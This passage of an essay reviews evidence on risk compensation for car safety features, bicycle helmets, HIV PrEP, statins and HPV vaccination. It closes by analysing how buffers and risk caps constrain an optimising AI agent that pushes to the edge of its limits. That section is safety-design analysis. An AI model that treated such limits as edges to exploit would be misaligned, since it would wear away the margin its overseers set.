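Under these rules, a large response requires people to notice the protection, be affected by it, want to act differently and be free to do so. The table applies these conditions to the cases so far.

| Protection | Do drivers notice it? | Does it affect them? | Have they a motive to respond? | Are they free to respond? | What they did |
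|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | at first, then less | not the car's handling | some | yes | little change in most road studies |
| Antilock brakes, taxi drivers | yes | better braking and steering | strong | yes | drove faster or closer |
| Antilock brakes, other drivers | often not | mainly in emergencies | some | yes | no clear change on public roads |
| Stability control | rarely | mainly in a skid | some | yes | kept a large safety gain |
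| Safer racing cars | yes | less danger in a crash | very strong | within the racing rules | drove more recklessly |

The factors fit these cases fairly well. They also explain why a taxi driver and a commuter may respond very differently to antilock brakes, a difference that a single offset would hide. They are less helpful for predicting how much drivers will compensate. Drivers notice street lights, see better because of them, want to get home sooner and are free to speed up, yet lighting still prevents many accidents.

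Such a table is also easy to fill in after seeing the results. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, repeats Rune Elvik's complaint that Wilde's theory can explain any finding. "Motivation" could be used in the same way, since someone can always say afterwards that drivers who didn't respond to a new device had no motive. To test the four factors properly, researchers would have to rate a device on each one before they knew how people would respond to it.

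Control is the easiest factor to check in advance and often the easiest to change. A speed limiter would have stopped Munich's taxi drivers from using better brakes to drive faster on the open road, but not from following the car in front more closely.

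## Bicycle and sports helmets

By Hedlund's factors, cyclists might well take more risks when they wear a helmet, because they know they are wearing it, often want to go faster, and are usually free to do so. However, a helmet, like a seat belt, doesn't change how the vehicle handles. Critics of helmets make three claims that need different evidence: that wearers take more risks, that drivers take more risks around them, and that helmet laws discourage cycling.

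### Risk-taking by the wearer

In the best-known experiment, which involved no cycling, Gamble and Walker (2016, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*) told 80 people at the University of Bath that they were in an eye-tracking study. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of them to wear an eye tracker mounted on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear one mounted on a baseball cap. The eye tracking was a sham, and the helmet was not presented as safety equipment. Participants then pumped up balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned pretend money, but a balloon could burst at any point up to the 128th pump, and participants then lost the money for that balloon.

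People in helmets pumped the balloons that didn't burst an average of 40 times, compared with 31 for people in caps, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. People in helmets also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking, but they were no less anxious than people in caps.

Peltzman's argument can't explain this, because a helmet doesn't reduce what people lose when a balloon bursts. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of protection, which made them bolder in general. If that also happens on the road, cyclists in helmets might take risks that a helmet doesn't protect against. But the game is a poor substitute for traffic. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any point, stopping at 64 pumps earns the most on average. The people in helmets came closer to this strategy than the people in caps, who were too cautious.

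A later experiment in Jena gave partial support. According to Therapy Toronto's *Study suggests wearing a bike helmet can modify behaviour*, 40 people chose between riskier and safer gambles in a card game, and half of them wore helmets under the same cover story. Schmidt and colleagues (2019) found that the helmet group took the riskier gamble about half the time, regardless of how risky it was. They concluded that helmets make people indifferent to risk, which is different from making them want more of it.

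*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) describes three Norwegian experiments that measured the same people's cycling speed with and without a helmet. In the first, 35 people rode 400 metres downhill. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while the others showed no difference. The second, with 27 people, had the same result. In the third, people who didn't routinely wear helmets had time to get used to one, but still didn't slow down when they took it off.

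The researchers who ran the first two experiments interpreted the results as supporting risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues count them as evidence against it, because slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that putting one on makes anyone speed up. Testing whether people speed up when they put on a helmet is the right way to assess a helmet law, which affects people who don't usually wear one. But regular wearers seem to take their protection into account when they choose a speed, much as Henderson slowed down when his daughter undid her seat belt. They might have become faster over years of wearing a helmet, which a short experiment would miss.

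In Bordeaux, researchers lent out bicycles, gave some of the borrowers free helmets and filmed them around the city. Men with helmets averaged 19.2 km/h and men without them 16.8 km/h, while women showed no difference. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, object that nobody had measured the men's speed before the helmets were given out. Men wore helmets in only 5% of the observations, and the men who wore them may have been the faster riders, or on longer rides at the weekend.

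Trip length seems to affect comparisons of cycling speed with and without a helmet. Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018), in *Risk compensation?*, put cameras and speed sensors on the bicycles of 76 people in and around Chemnitz, Germany, and recorded 3,416 trips, following each rider for four weeks. Average speed was 16.1 km/h with a helmet and 15.0 km/h without, but trips with a helmet were also longer (4.5 km compared with 2.7 km), and people ride faster on long trips. After adjusting for trip length, age, sex, type of bicycle and differences between riders, the team found no significant overall effect of helmets on speed.

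Their model does not rule out an effect in men. Its coefficients imply that a 53-year-old man riding an ordinary bicycle on a trip of average length goes about 1.2 km/h faster with a helmet, while a woman of the same age goes only 0.2 km/h faster. That resembles the Bordeaux result but could also reflect the type of trip. When the team analysed trips with and without helmets separately, men were faster than women by a smaller margin on the trips with helmets, the opposite of what a larger effect in men would produce.

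Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. The two supporting studies, both from Walker's laboratory, were the balloon experiment and a study of drivers, so neither shows a cyclist riding more dangerously. Ten of the 23 found that people wearing helmets behaved more safely.

The count makes the case against risk compensation look stronger than it is. Sixteen of the studies used surveys or crash records, where selection could hide a response to the helmet. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* mentions a more recent study in which cyclists who always wore helmets reported more risky situations, but selection could affect that result too.

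A helmet law avoids part of this problem. When New South Wales introduced one, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77% in a year, and the share of cyclists obeying traffic rules rose slightly, according to an Australian report. Esmaeilikia and colleagues mention the report but exclude it from their count because it wasn't peer-reviewed. As with Newfoundland's belt law, a sizeable shift towards riskier behaviour should have been visible, unless the law also made the less obedient cyclists stop cycling.

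### How drivers treat helmeted cyclists

For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (2007), the psychologist Ian Walker rode 320 km around Salisbury and Bristol with a hidden distance sensor on his bicycle. He rode at set distances from the edge of the road, with and without a helmet, and recorded 2,355 overtakes. Drivers passed about 8.5 cm closer when he wore the helmet. A bus and a lorry hit him during the study, both times while he was wearing it, but that could easily have been chance.

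Walker offers two explanations for why drivers passed closer when he wore a helmet. They may think a helmeted cyclist would be less badly hurt in a collision, in which case they are taking more risk because someone else has protection. Or they may expect a helmeted cyclist to be less likely to swerve. An earlier British study had found that drivers often consider helmeted cyclists more sensible and predictable. Drivers also responded to other aspects of his appearance, leaving 14 cm more room when he wore a long wig and looked like a woman from behind.

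Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed the same data. Allowing for vehicle size, city and distance from the kerb reduced the difference to 5.8 cm. They argued that safety depends on how often cars pass dangerously close, which they defined as within a metre. Wearing a helmet had no significant effect on how often this happened. They also tried other cut-offs. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that passes within the cut-off were more common with a helmet.

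| Cut-off | Passes within it | Share with helmet | Share without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 13 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.01 (0.33–3.11) |
| 1 m | 109 | 5.2% | 4.1% | 1.13 (0.76–1.68) |
| 1.5 m | 1,102 | 51% | 43% | 1.21 (1.02–1.44) |
| 2 m | 2,065 | 90% | 85% | 1.46 (1.13–1.89) |

The result changes with the cut-off because a cut-off discards most of the information about passing distance. With a limit of one metre, a pass at 1.01 metres counts the same as one at 3 metres. Only 109 passes fall below that limit, too few to detect a modest difference. At 1.5 metres, the legal minimum in Spain and Germany, there are ten times as many close passes and the difference becomes statistically significant.

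In *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2019), Walker and Robinson replied that a slightly different definition of "close" reverses Olivier and Walter's conclusion. They put the shift in distances at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the distances follow a bell curve and all shift by that much, the share of passes within a metre should rise from 4.1% to about 6%, but the observed share was 5.2%. We therefore can't tell from these data whether helmets made dangerous passes more common or only made wide passes slightly closer.

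Olivier and Walter also blame the result on an overly large sample, and show that the difference is often not significant in smaller samples drawn from Walker's data. This is a bad argument, because a large sample doesn't make a false positive more likely at a given significance level, and small samples often miss small effects.

Their point about practical importance is better. Riding a metre further from the kerb reduced Walker's clearance by 28 cm, nearly five times the adjusted effect of the helmet. He was also the only rider and knew what he was testing, so he may have ridden differently with the helmet on. Scientific American's *Do Helmets Attract Cars to Cyclists?* quotes him as saying the implication is that other mechanisms cancel out any protection from helmets. A difference of a few centimetres in average clearance, with no measured effect on collisions, can't support that conclusion.

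An ice hockey player whose face is covered might hit harder or be less careful with the stick, and opponents might be rougher in return. *Head and Neck Injuries Among Ice Hockey Players* (Benson, Mohtadi and colleagues, 1999) followed 642 Canadian university players for a season. Half the teams wore full face shields and half wore shields covering only the upper face. Players with half shields were more than twice as likely to cut their faces and about ten times as likely to injure their teeth. Rates of concussion and neck injury did not differ significantly between the groups. If full shields had made the game much rougher, those injuries should have been more common with full shields, though chance or differences between the teams could have hidden a modest increase.

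### Helmet laws and the number of cyclists

A law that persuades people to stop cycling reduces injuries without making anyone's ride safer. It also costs people the exercise. Cycling UK's *Cycle helmets* (2019), a briefing from a British cycling charity, lists large falls in cycling after helmet laws:

| Place | Change in cycling |
|---|---|
| Melbourne | down 36% in the first year |
| Perth, two bridges | down 26% at first, almost 40% after three years |
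| Nova Scotia | down more than 60% in the year of the law |
| New Zealand | down 26% at first, 51% after twelve years |

Cycling UK (2024) reports that observers in New South Wales counted 44% fewer child cyclists in the second year of the helmet law. But Olivier, Esmaeilikia and Grzebieta reviewed the research in *Bicycle helmets* and reached a different conclusion. According to DriveSmartBC's *RESEARCH*, they found 13 studies that did not support the idea that helmet laws reduce cycling, eight with mixed results and two that supported it.

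Neither list settles whether helmet laws reduce cycling. Counts at a few places before and after a law can change with the weather or the routes people take, and many things besides a helmet law could have reduced cycling in New Zealand over twelve years. On the other hand, a tally of studies counts a weak study the same as a strong one, and a fall of a third within a year would be large for ordinary fluctuation. Laws probably deter some people in some places, but these figures don't give a reliable average effect.

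Høye (2018) concludes that the adverse effects of helmet laws need not be large or lasting. She also notes that the cyclists a law may deter are among those with the highest injury risk and the smallest health gains from cycling. If they stopped cycling, injuries would fall, and a researcher who credited that fall to helmets would overestimate how well helmets work.

One study found that cycling deaths in Australia fell by 46% after helmet laws were introduced. If cycling had fallen by 36% across Australia, as a count in Melbourne suggests, deaths per cyclist would have fallen by only 16%. Høye avoids this problem by comparing head injuries among cyclists who crash, and finds that helmet laws reduce them. But this comparison can't detect risk compensation that causes more crashes.

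### How much compensation would cancel the benefit

The largest body of evidence on helmets compares injured cyclists who were wearing one with those who weren't. Olivier and Creighton pooled 40 such studies, covering 64,000 injured cyclists according to the Australian news site Crikey. The table uses their odds ratios as reported in *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023). If a helmet multiplies the risk of an injury in a crash by 0.5, crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit. In general, they would have to rise by 1/ratio − 1.

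| Injury | Odds ratio with a helmet (95% interval) | Rise in crashes that would cancel the benefit | Range from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any head injury | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) | 104% | 75–138% |
| Serious head injury | 0.31 (0.25–0.37) | 223% | 170–300% |
| Fatal head injury | 0.35 (0.14–0.88) | 186% | 14–614% |
| Facial injury | 0.67 (0.56–0.81) | 49% | 23–79% |

Helmeted cyclists would need to crash more than three times as often to cancel the helmet's benefit against serious head injuries. Nothing in the speed studies suggests a response of that size. If the whole difference in speed among the Bordeaux men was due to risk compensation, helmets made them 14% faster. If serious crashes also rise with the fourth power of speed, they would increase by 71%, which would cancel about a third of the benefit.

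The figures for deaths are less certain. Høye's later analysis of 55 studies gives an odds ratio of 0.29 for fatal head injuries, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.56. Even at 0.56, crashes would have to rise by 79% to cancel the benefit. But *Bicycle helmets are associated with fewer and less severe head injuries* (2024), a study of one Norwegian trauma centre, found no significant difference in deaths between patients with and without helmets, although helmeted patients had fewer head injuries and fewer brain operations.

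Odds ratios also exaggerate the reduction in risk when an injury is common. If 30% of injured cyclists without helmets have a head injury, an odds ratio of 0.49 means about 17% of those with helmets do. A 73% rise in crashes would then cancel the benefit, instead of the 104% rise calculated by treating the odds ratio as a ratio of risks.

Selection could also distort these estimates. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that if helmet wearers are more cautious, such studies underestimate how much helmets protect. The studies seem at least as likely to overestimate it, because cautious people may have slower, milder crashes and so fewer head injuries with or without a helmet. But even if the true ratio for serious head injuries were 0.5 instead of 0.31, crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit.

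Compensation could cancel the benefit more easily if we count all injuries, because a helmet doesn't protect the arms or legs. Suppose 100 crashes without helmets cause 10 serious head injuries and 20 other serious injuries. Helmets would cut the head injuries to about 3, leaving 23 serious injuries instead of 30. A 30% rise in crashes would bring the total back to about 30, although only about 4 of those would be head injuries, compared with 10 without helmets.

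## Protective medicines

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), usually a daily pill, protects against HIV but not against gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis, which are bacterial infections that also spread through sex. Von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning risk compensation*, put its effectiveness against HIV above 99%, though people who often miss pills get less protection. Condoms reduce the risk of all four infections, so someone who starts PrEP and gives up condoms has a much lower risk of HIV but a higher risk of the other three.

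Users of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) would have to change their behaviour a great deal to cancel its benefit. *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among men-who-have-sex-with-men in England in 2016* considers a case in which PrEP prevents 64% of infections and risk compensation raises users' underlying risk by 20%, a figure the researchers chose arbitrarily. Of every 100 infections that would have happened without PrEP, 43 still happen instead of 36, so the offset is 0.11. The underlying risk would have to rise by 178% to cancel the benefit. If PrEP is 99% effective, the risk would have to reach 100 times its original level.

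PrEP does not protect against bacterial infections, so any extra cases caused by riskier behavior are not offset by a protective effect. The same is true of the extra pedestrian deaths when drivers get safer cars, except that PrEP users bear some of the harm themselves.

### Condom use after starting PrEP

Sex workers have an unusually strong reason to give up condoms, because clients pay more for sex without one. In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) tested whether PrEP led sex workers in Dakar, Senegal, to give up condoms. They randomly assigned 300 women to be referred for PrEP straight away and 200 to wait. Three to eight months after the referrals, interviewers who didn't know each woman's group asked about her last three clients.

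By then 46% of the first group and 11% of the second were taking PrEP. Women in the first group were 11 percentage points more likely to report using a condom with all three clients, with a confidence interval of 1 to 21 points. For the most recent client alone, the difference was 3 points and could have been due to chance.

The analysis included only 308 of the trial's 500 women, because 95 refused the interview or couldn't be found and 97 said they no longer did sex work. The two groups lost similar shares of women, which makes it less likely that the losses created the result. But the smaller sample left a lot of uncertainty. For women who took PrEP because of the referral, the estimated change in condom use with the last client ranged from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 26.

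The women may also have exaggerated their condom use, particularly if a health worker had just advised them to keep using condoms. To check this, the team gave each woman a list of statements and asked only how many were true. Only some lists included a statement about using a condom, so the difference in the average count showed what share of women had used one. Among the women waiting for PrEP, this method put condom use about 15 percentage points lower than the direct question did. It still gave no sign that PrEP reduced condom use, but it was too imprecise to rule out a reduction.

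These women may have kept using condoms partly because they didn't fully trust the pill. When the team asked the 97 PrEP users how likely they would be to catch HIV from an infected partner, 38% thought it very unlikely with PrEP alone, 40% with a condom alone, and 91% with both. People who think the combination is safer still have a good reason to use a condom, even if they care only about HIV. Toh and colleagues warn that condom use could fall as trust in PrEP grows, or as more clients learn about it and press for sex without condoms.

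In Los Angeles, by contrast, men on PrEP reported more sex without condoms. Mesner, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, followed 397 young Black and Hispanic men who have sex with men and tested them for gonorrhea and chlamydia every six months. Men who were on PrEP at one visit reported sex without a condom with an average of 2.5 more partners over the next six months than men who were not, after adjustment for their earlier number of partners and other differences. This is a large difference, since the average at the start of the study was about four partners.

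The rate of gonorrhoea and chlamydia was 25% lower on PrEP, with a margin of error from 55% lower to 27% higher. Seventeen men caught HIV during the study, and none reported taking PrEP at the time.

Mesner and colleagues tested everyone on the same schedule, so PrEP users would not appear to have more infections just because the study tested them more often. But PrEP users also got more tests outside the study. Suppose two men catch chlamydia in February, and only one is on PrEP. He has a routine check in March, gets antibiotics, and tests negative at his study visit in June. The other man has no symptoms and is still infected in June. The study would record only the second man's infection. Mesner and colleagues accept that they may have missed short infections, so their result is better evidence of how many men had an infection at each visit than of how many caught one.

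They also argue that early treatment stops people from passing infections on. If so, a PrEP programme could reduce infections in the population even while its users take more risks.

Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues (2026), in *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections*, found no increase in infections among 650 women at family planning clinics in Kenya. Over a year, 19.2% of those who began PrEP at the start of the study had gonorrhoea or chlamydia, compared with 18.9% of those who declined it. The laboratory analysed the follow-up samples only after the study had ended, so the women's testing habits matter less than in Los Angeles. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the margin of error ranged from 24% fewer infections to 61% more.

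Condom use among these women could not have fallen much, because around nine in ten had not used a condom the last time they had sex, both before and during the study. Before starting PrEP, 12% of the women who went on to take it had reported a recent new partner, compared with 7% of those who declined. During the study, the women who started PrEP were about 1.5 times as likely as the others to report a new partner. Because this gap existed beforehand and didn't grow, it doesn't suggest risk compensation.

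### Do bacterial infections rise?

Studies of men who have sex with men have more often found an increase. *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies in which people knew they were taking PrEP. The odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis were 59% higher on PrEP. The odds of any bacterial sexually transmitted infection were 24% higher, a difference that could narrowly be due to chance, but they were 47% higher in studies that finished in 2016 or later. Perhaps men became more willing to rely on PrEP as evidence accumulated that it worked.

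In most of these studies, some men used condoms less, but no study found a significant rise in the share of men who had any sex without a condom. The increases were mainly in how often men had sex without condoms or how many partners they did so with. PrEP therefore seems to have affected men who already went without condoms more than men who always used them.

Georgiadis, Papamichail and colleagues (2024) later pooled 23 studies with 11,776 participants in *The impact of HIV preexposure prophylaxis on bacterial sexually transmitted infection occurrence*. After men started PrEP, diagnoses of any bacterial infection rose by 15%, chlamydia by 31% and gonorrhoea by 17%, while syphilis diagnoses hardly changed. Neither review shows how much of the increase came from changes in behaviour, because two other things happen when men start PrEP.

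The first is that they get tested much more often. Many bacterial infections cause no symptoms, so people find out about them only through a test. *Evaluating the introduction of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, a German national evaluation, describes a study that screened men at high risk and found that 85% of the infections caused no symptoms. At that rate, if 100 men have an infection and only those with symptoms see a doctor, 15 infections are recorded, whereas testing all 100 men would raise the record to 100 without any change in behaviour. One round of screening exaggerates the share without symptoms, because men with symptoms have often been treated already. In *Sexually transmitted infections among pre-exposure prophylaxis users in a Swedish multi-centre cohort*, recorded gonorrhoea and chlamydia rose by 56% after men joined a PrEP programme, but testing rose by about 70%.

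The second is that men tend to start PrEP when their risk is already rising. Von Schreeb and colleagues give the examples of a man who has just left a monogamous relationship or downloaded a dating app. To examine the timing, they used laboratory records for 1,326 users in and around Copenhagen to compare each person's infections before and after starting PrEP.

| Infections on PrEP compared with before | Ratio |
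|---|---|
| Any bacterial infection, as recorded | 2.15 |
| Any bacterial infection, adjusted for testing and age | 1.35 |
| The same, leaving out the six months before PrEP | 1.91 |
| Genital gonorrhoea, as recorded | 1.66 |
| Genital gonorrhoea, adjusted for testing and age | 0.66 |

Infections began to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP, so von Schreeb and colleagues conclude that the increase isn't a sign of risk compensation.

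That conclusion is too strong. In Denmark, an infection within the previous 24 weeks was one of the grounds for prescribing PrEP, so infections would cluster just before the first prescription even in men whose behaviour had been steady for years. This raises the "before" rate and can hide an increase that PrEP did cause. Leaving out the six months before the first prescription removes the cluster and raises the adjusted ratio from 1.35 to 1.91, but it also removes infections that belong in a fair comparison. The team thinks the true ratio lies between these two figures, both well above 1. PrEP might also lead a man to prolong a riskier period that fear of HIV would otherwise have ended, and the date when his infections began to rise can't rule this out.

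Genital gonorrhoea is a useful check because it usually causes symptoms, so men are likely to discover it without routine screening. Recorded cases rose by 66%, which extra testing can't easily explain. Adjusting for testing turns this rise into a fall of 34%, but von Schreeb and colleagues suspect that result is misleading. The men probably did have more risky sex while on PrEP than before, though the drug may not have been the reason.

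The timing of prescriptions can greatly distort such comparisons. In *Risk of sexually transmitted infections among U.S. military service members*, a study of American servicemen, the risk of infection was 79% lower while men were on PrEP than while they were off it. PrEP doesn't kill the bacteria responsible, so it can't have prevented the infections directly. More likely, infections often led to a prescription and so fell in the period before PrEP. The researchers adjusted for men's reasons for starting PrEP, but this may not have removed the distortion.

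*Sexual behaviour and incidence of sexually transmitted infections* followed 367 PrEP users in Amsterdam for up to four years. After adjustment for age and testing, infections were 23% lower in the second year and 22% lower in the third than in the first. They were also somewhat lower in the fourth year, but that could be chance. If users had taken more risks as their confidence in PrEP grew, infections should have kept rising. The decline may have occurred because some men had passed through a risky period, and regular treatment may also have reduced the number of infected partners.

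### Why blinded trials can't settle it

A blinded trial, in which nobody knows who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, is normally the best way to isolate a drug's effect. Such trials work well for measuring how PrEP acts on the virus, but they are poorly suited to studying risk compensation because it depends on what people believe.

Comparing the two groups in a blinded trial of PrEP can't show whether trusting the drug changes people's behaviour, because both groups have the same reason to trust their pills. If that trust led everyone to double their number of partners without condoms, the difference between the groups would still be zero. Comparing participants' behaviour with their own past behaviour doesn't help much either. They know that their pill may be a placebo and that the trial is testing whether the drug works, so they have less reason to rely on it than a patient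 whose doctor prescribes a proven medicine.

Traeger and colleagues excluded blinded trials for this reason. They note that an earlier review, which found no risk compensation, included mostly blinded trials.

An open trial with random assignment avoids the problem. PROUD, a British trial that Traeger and colleagues included, gave 544 men PrEP either immediately or after a delay, and each man knew which group he was in. More men in the immediate group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, but von Schreeb and colleagues note that the trial found no link between PrEP and bacterial infections. This is probably the best evidence on men who have sex with men, because assignment was random. It suggests that some men took more risks, and that any effect on infections was too small for a trial of this size to detect. Repeating the trial now would be unethical, because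 half the participants would have to go without a drug that prevents HIV.

### Whether the concept fits patients

Rojas Castro and colleagues want researchers to stop organising the study of PrEP around risk compensation. One of their arguments is that PrEP is meant to prevent HIV, so researchers should ask whether changes in behaviour undermine that. There is almost no sign that they do. Researchers instead count partners, sex without condoms, or infections that PrEP was never meant to prevent, and treat any increase as evidence against the drug.

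They also argue that the concept leaves out much of what users value. In one set of interviews, men said they had gone from constantly worrying about HIV to feeling safe. Some had never used condoms regularly, so it made no sense to them to say that PrEP had replaced condoms. Others had planned to stop using condoms once they were on PrEP but kept using them. Rojas Castro and colleagues conclude that the changes were more emotional than behavioural. In interviews with 41 participants in PROUD, about half said they were taking more risks, but all of them had had some sex without condoms before.

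Their third argument is about moral judgement. In 2015, opponents of introducing PrEP rapidly wrote that decision-makers still lacked information on questions such as "the relevance of being free of fear of HIV infection when having sex". Rojas Castro and colleagues see this as an attempt to use the fear of disease to control people's sex lives. They point out that people raised the same worry about the contraceptive pill, treatment for syphilis, clean needles for drug users and the morning-after pill. If officials delay a drug because its users might enjoy sex more, some people will catch HIV while they wait.

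The last argument is a good reason not to withhold PrEP, but it doesn't show that the concept of risk compensation is wrong. Peltzman's theory doesn't imply that people who use up some of their added safety are acting badly or foolishly, and a sex life with less fear and more intimacy is as real a benefit as a shorter drive. A researcher can count that benefit and still ask how many extra infections come with it. Wilde's theory fits PrEP users much worse, because it predicts that they would take enough extra risk to cancel out the protection.

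There are also practical reasons to keep measuring. Bacterial infections spread to partners who may not have agreed to any extra risk, and some are becoming harder to treat. In *Retrospective analysis of sexually transmitted infections among people living with HIV*, Arcos-Rueda, Ramos-Ruperto and colleagues (2025) grew gonorrhoea from eight samples at a Madrid clinic, and seven of the strains resisted quinolones, a common class of antibiotic. Clinics can also use measurements to decide where to concentrate their help. Rojas Castro and colleagues themselves cite an analysis in which a quarter of PrEP users had just over three quarters of the infections.

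People who don't take PrEP may hear that HIV is now easy to avoid and stop using condoms, although no drug protects them. Rojas Castro and colleagues discuss this possibility, which Holt and Murphy call community-level risk compensation. So far the spread of PrEP seems to have protected people who don't take it, because fewer of their partners have HIV. But this protection depends on enough people taking PrEP, and a study that follows only PrEP users would miss any harm to others. Traeger and colleagues recommend monitoring changes in behavior as PrEP spreads so that clinics can respond. Such monitoring requires the concept of risk compensation, or a very similar one under another name.

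### Statins and diet

Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks by lowering cholesterol. A patient who sees a good cholesterol result may decide that it is safe to eat fatty foods such as cheese again. But a good diet also protects against problems that statins don't, such as obesity.

Sugiyama and colleagues found the best-known evidence for risk compensation with medicines in American health surveys. *Statins decrease leptin expression in human white adipocytes* reports that statin users in 2009–2010 ate 9.6% more calories than users in 1999–2000, which would be about 190 more for someone eating 2,000 calories a day. *Are Lipid-Lowering and Antihypertensive Medications Used as Complements to Heart-Healthy Diets?* reports that users' fat intake also rose, while people not on statins showed no such increases.

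But each survey questioned different people. If doctors had begun prescribing statins to patients with milder problems, who had never dieted strictly, the average user would have eaten more even if no individual changed their diet. The same review describes a survey of 1,458 Swedish adults in which statin users were more likely than others to avoid fatty food and eat fibre. *Statin-use and perceptions of high cholesterol as predictors of healthy lifestyle behaviours* points out that those users had higher risks of heart disease and may have had more advice from doctors. That study found no link between statins and a low-fat diet in Nigeria, though users there were less active, and poor health could explain both the statins and the inactivity. Researchers would need to follow the same patients from before their first prescription to find out whether statins change what people eat.

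### HPV vaccination and sexual behaviour

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and can cause cancer. The vaccine works best when given before people become sexually active, but some parents refuse it because they fear it will encourage their children to have sex.

The evidence against risk compensation is better for HPV vaccination than for statins. *HPV vaccination and sexual behaviour in healthcare seeking young women in Luxembourg* cites a Danish survey of 40,000 women, 3,800 of them vaccinated, which found no effect on age at first sex or number of partners. It also cites insurance records for more than 200,000 people, in which vaccinated people had more sexually transmitted infections. The researchers who analysed them didn't blame the vaccine, because infections had also risen among unvaccinated people over the same period. Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues (2019), in *HPV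 vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut*, reached the same conclusion for a group of college-age American men and women.

Some studies are too small to tell us much. One compared 493 girls vaccinated at 11 or 12 with 905 unvaccinated girls. The vaccinated girls had 32% fewer chlamydia infections, but the margin of error ran from 94% fewer to almost eight times as many. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates*, a review that includes this study, concludes with moderate certainty that vaccination probably doesn't increase sexual activity.

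Both economic theory and Hedlund's factors would predict little response. The vaccine prevents a cancer that usually appears decades after infection, and few teenagers were avoiding sex for fear of it. An 11-year-old vaccinated with the rest of the class may not remember a few years later what the injection was for.

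## What a buffer does to an optimising AI agent

People often leave part of their added protection unused, because they don't notice it or have little to gain from taking more risk. An AI agent that always chooses whatever earns the most reward might leave none of it unused. That suggests an argument against putting buffers around the things such an agent must not do:

1. The agent gains by going further.
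2. It will therefore go right up to whatever edge people set.
3. A buffer only moves the edge.
4. So a buffer adds no safety.

The first three steps are roughly right for a strong optimiser, but the fourth doesn't follow. A buffer moves the edge away from the danger, so an agent that sits exactly on the new edge is still the buffer's full width from the danger.

A cautious human operator might stay 10 units short of any limit, which would leave a margin even if the limit were set at the danger point. An optimiser adds no margin of its own, so the rule that sets the limit has to supply all of it. Whether that margin lasts when conditions change depends on how people write the rule.

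### A fixed limit

A fixed limit forbids going past a stated point, whatever the risk there. Suppose harm begins at position 100 and the agent's reward rises with its position, which could be the pressure in a tank or the load on a crane. The agent can't hold its position exactly, so the position varies around its target in a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 5, it is within 5 units of the target about two thirds of the time.

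If the rule lets the agent aim as high as 100, it aims at 100 and causes harm 50% of the time. If the rule stops it at 90, it aims at 90, and harm requires an error of two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. The agent still aims as high as the rule allows, as the argument implies, but harm is about 22 times rarer.

The 2.3% figure assumes a bell curve, but a buffer limits the risk for any distribution with standard deviation σ. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of ending up at least λ above the average is at most σ²/(σ² + λ²). With σ = 5 and a buffer of 10, that is 25/125, or 20%. Without a buffer, λ is zero and the upper limit is 100%.

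A fixed limit also preserves the safety gained from later improvements. If better equipment reduces the standard deviation to 2, the agent still aims at 90, and the chance of harm drops to about 1 in 3.5 million. If someone strengthens the tank so that harm begins at 110, the agent still aims at 90, even if it knows about both improvements and would otherwise aim higher.

Engineers put buffers of this kind, called back-offs, around optimising controllers in factories. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) gives the controller tighter limits than the real ones because the controller's model of the plant is imperfect. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) does the same for an agent that learns by trial and error. It reports that large back-offs keep the agent within the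 true limits but reduce its reward, which shows that a buffer does affect an optimiser.

### A cap on risk

A risk cap allows any conduct whose chance of harm stays under a stated figure. With a cap of 1%, the agent has to aim 2.33 standard deviations below the danger point:

aim = danger point − 2.33 × standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 5, the agent aims at 88.4. It would behave the same way under a fixed limit of 88.4. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) makes the same point with the example of a controller that maximises a single quantity. The two rules lead to different behaviour only when something changes.

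If the standard deviation falls to 2, the agent aims at 95.3. If harm begins at 110 instead of 100, the agent raises its aim by 10. The chance of harm stays at 1% in both cases, so the offset is 1 for both improvements. This is risk homeostasis by design, because someone has written the target level of risk into the rule, whereas Wilde had to assume that people have one. As in his theory, the way to reduce harm is to change the target. Lowering the cap to 0.1%, for example, would bring the aim down to 84.5.

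A buffer can survive under a risk cap if it is built into the cap's definition of harm. Suppose the rule counts any position above 90 as harm, although real harm begins at 100. The agent then aims at 78.4 and passes 100 less than once in 100,000 times. The buffer between 90 and 100 survives because the agent uses up only protection that lowers its risk as the rule measures it, and this buffer doesn't lower that measured risk.

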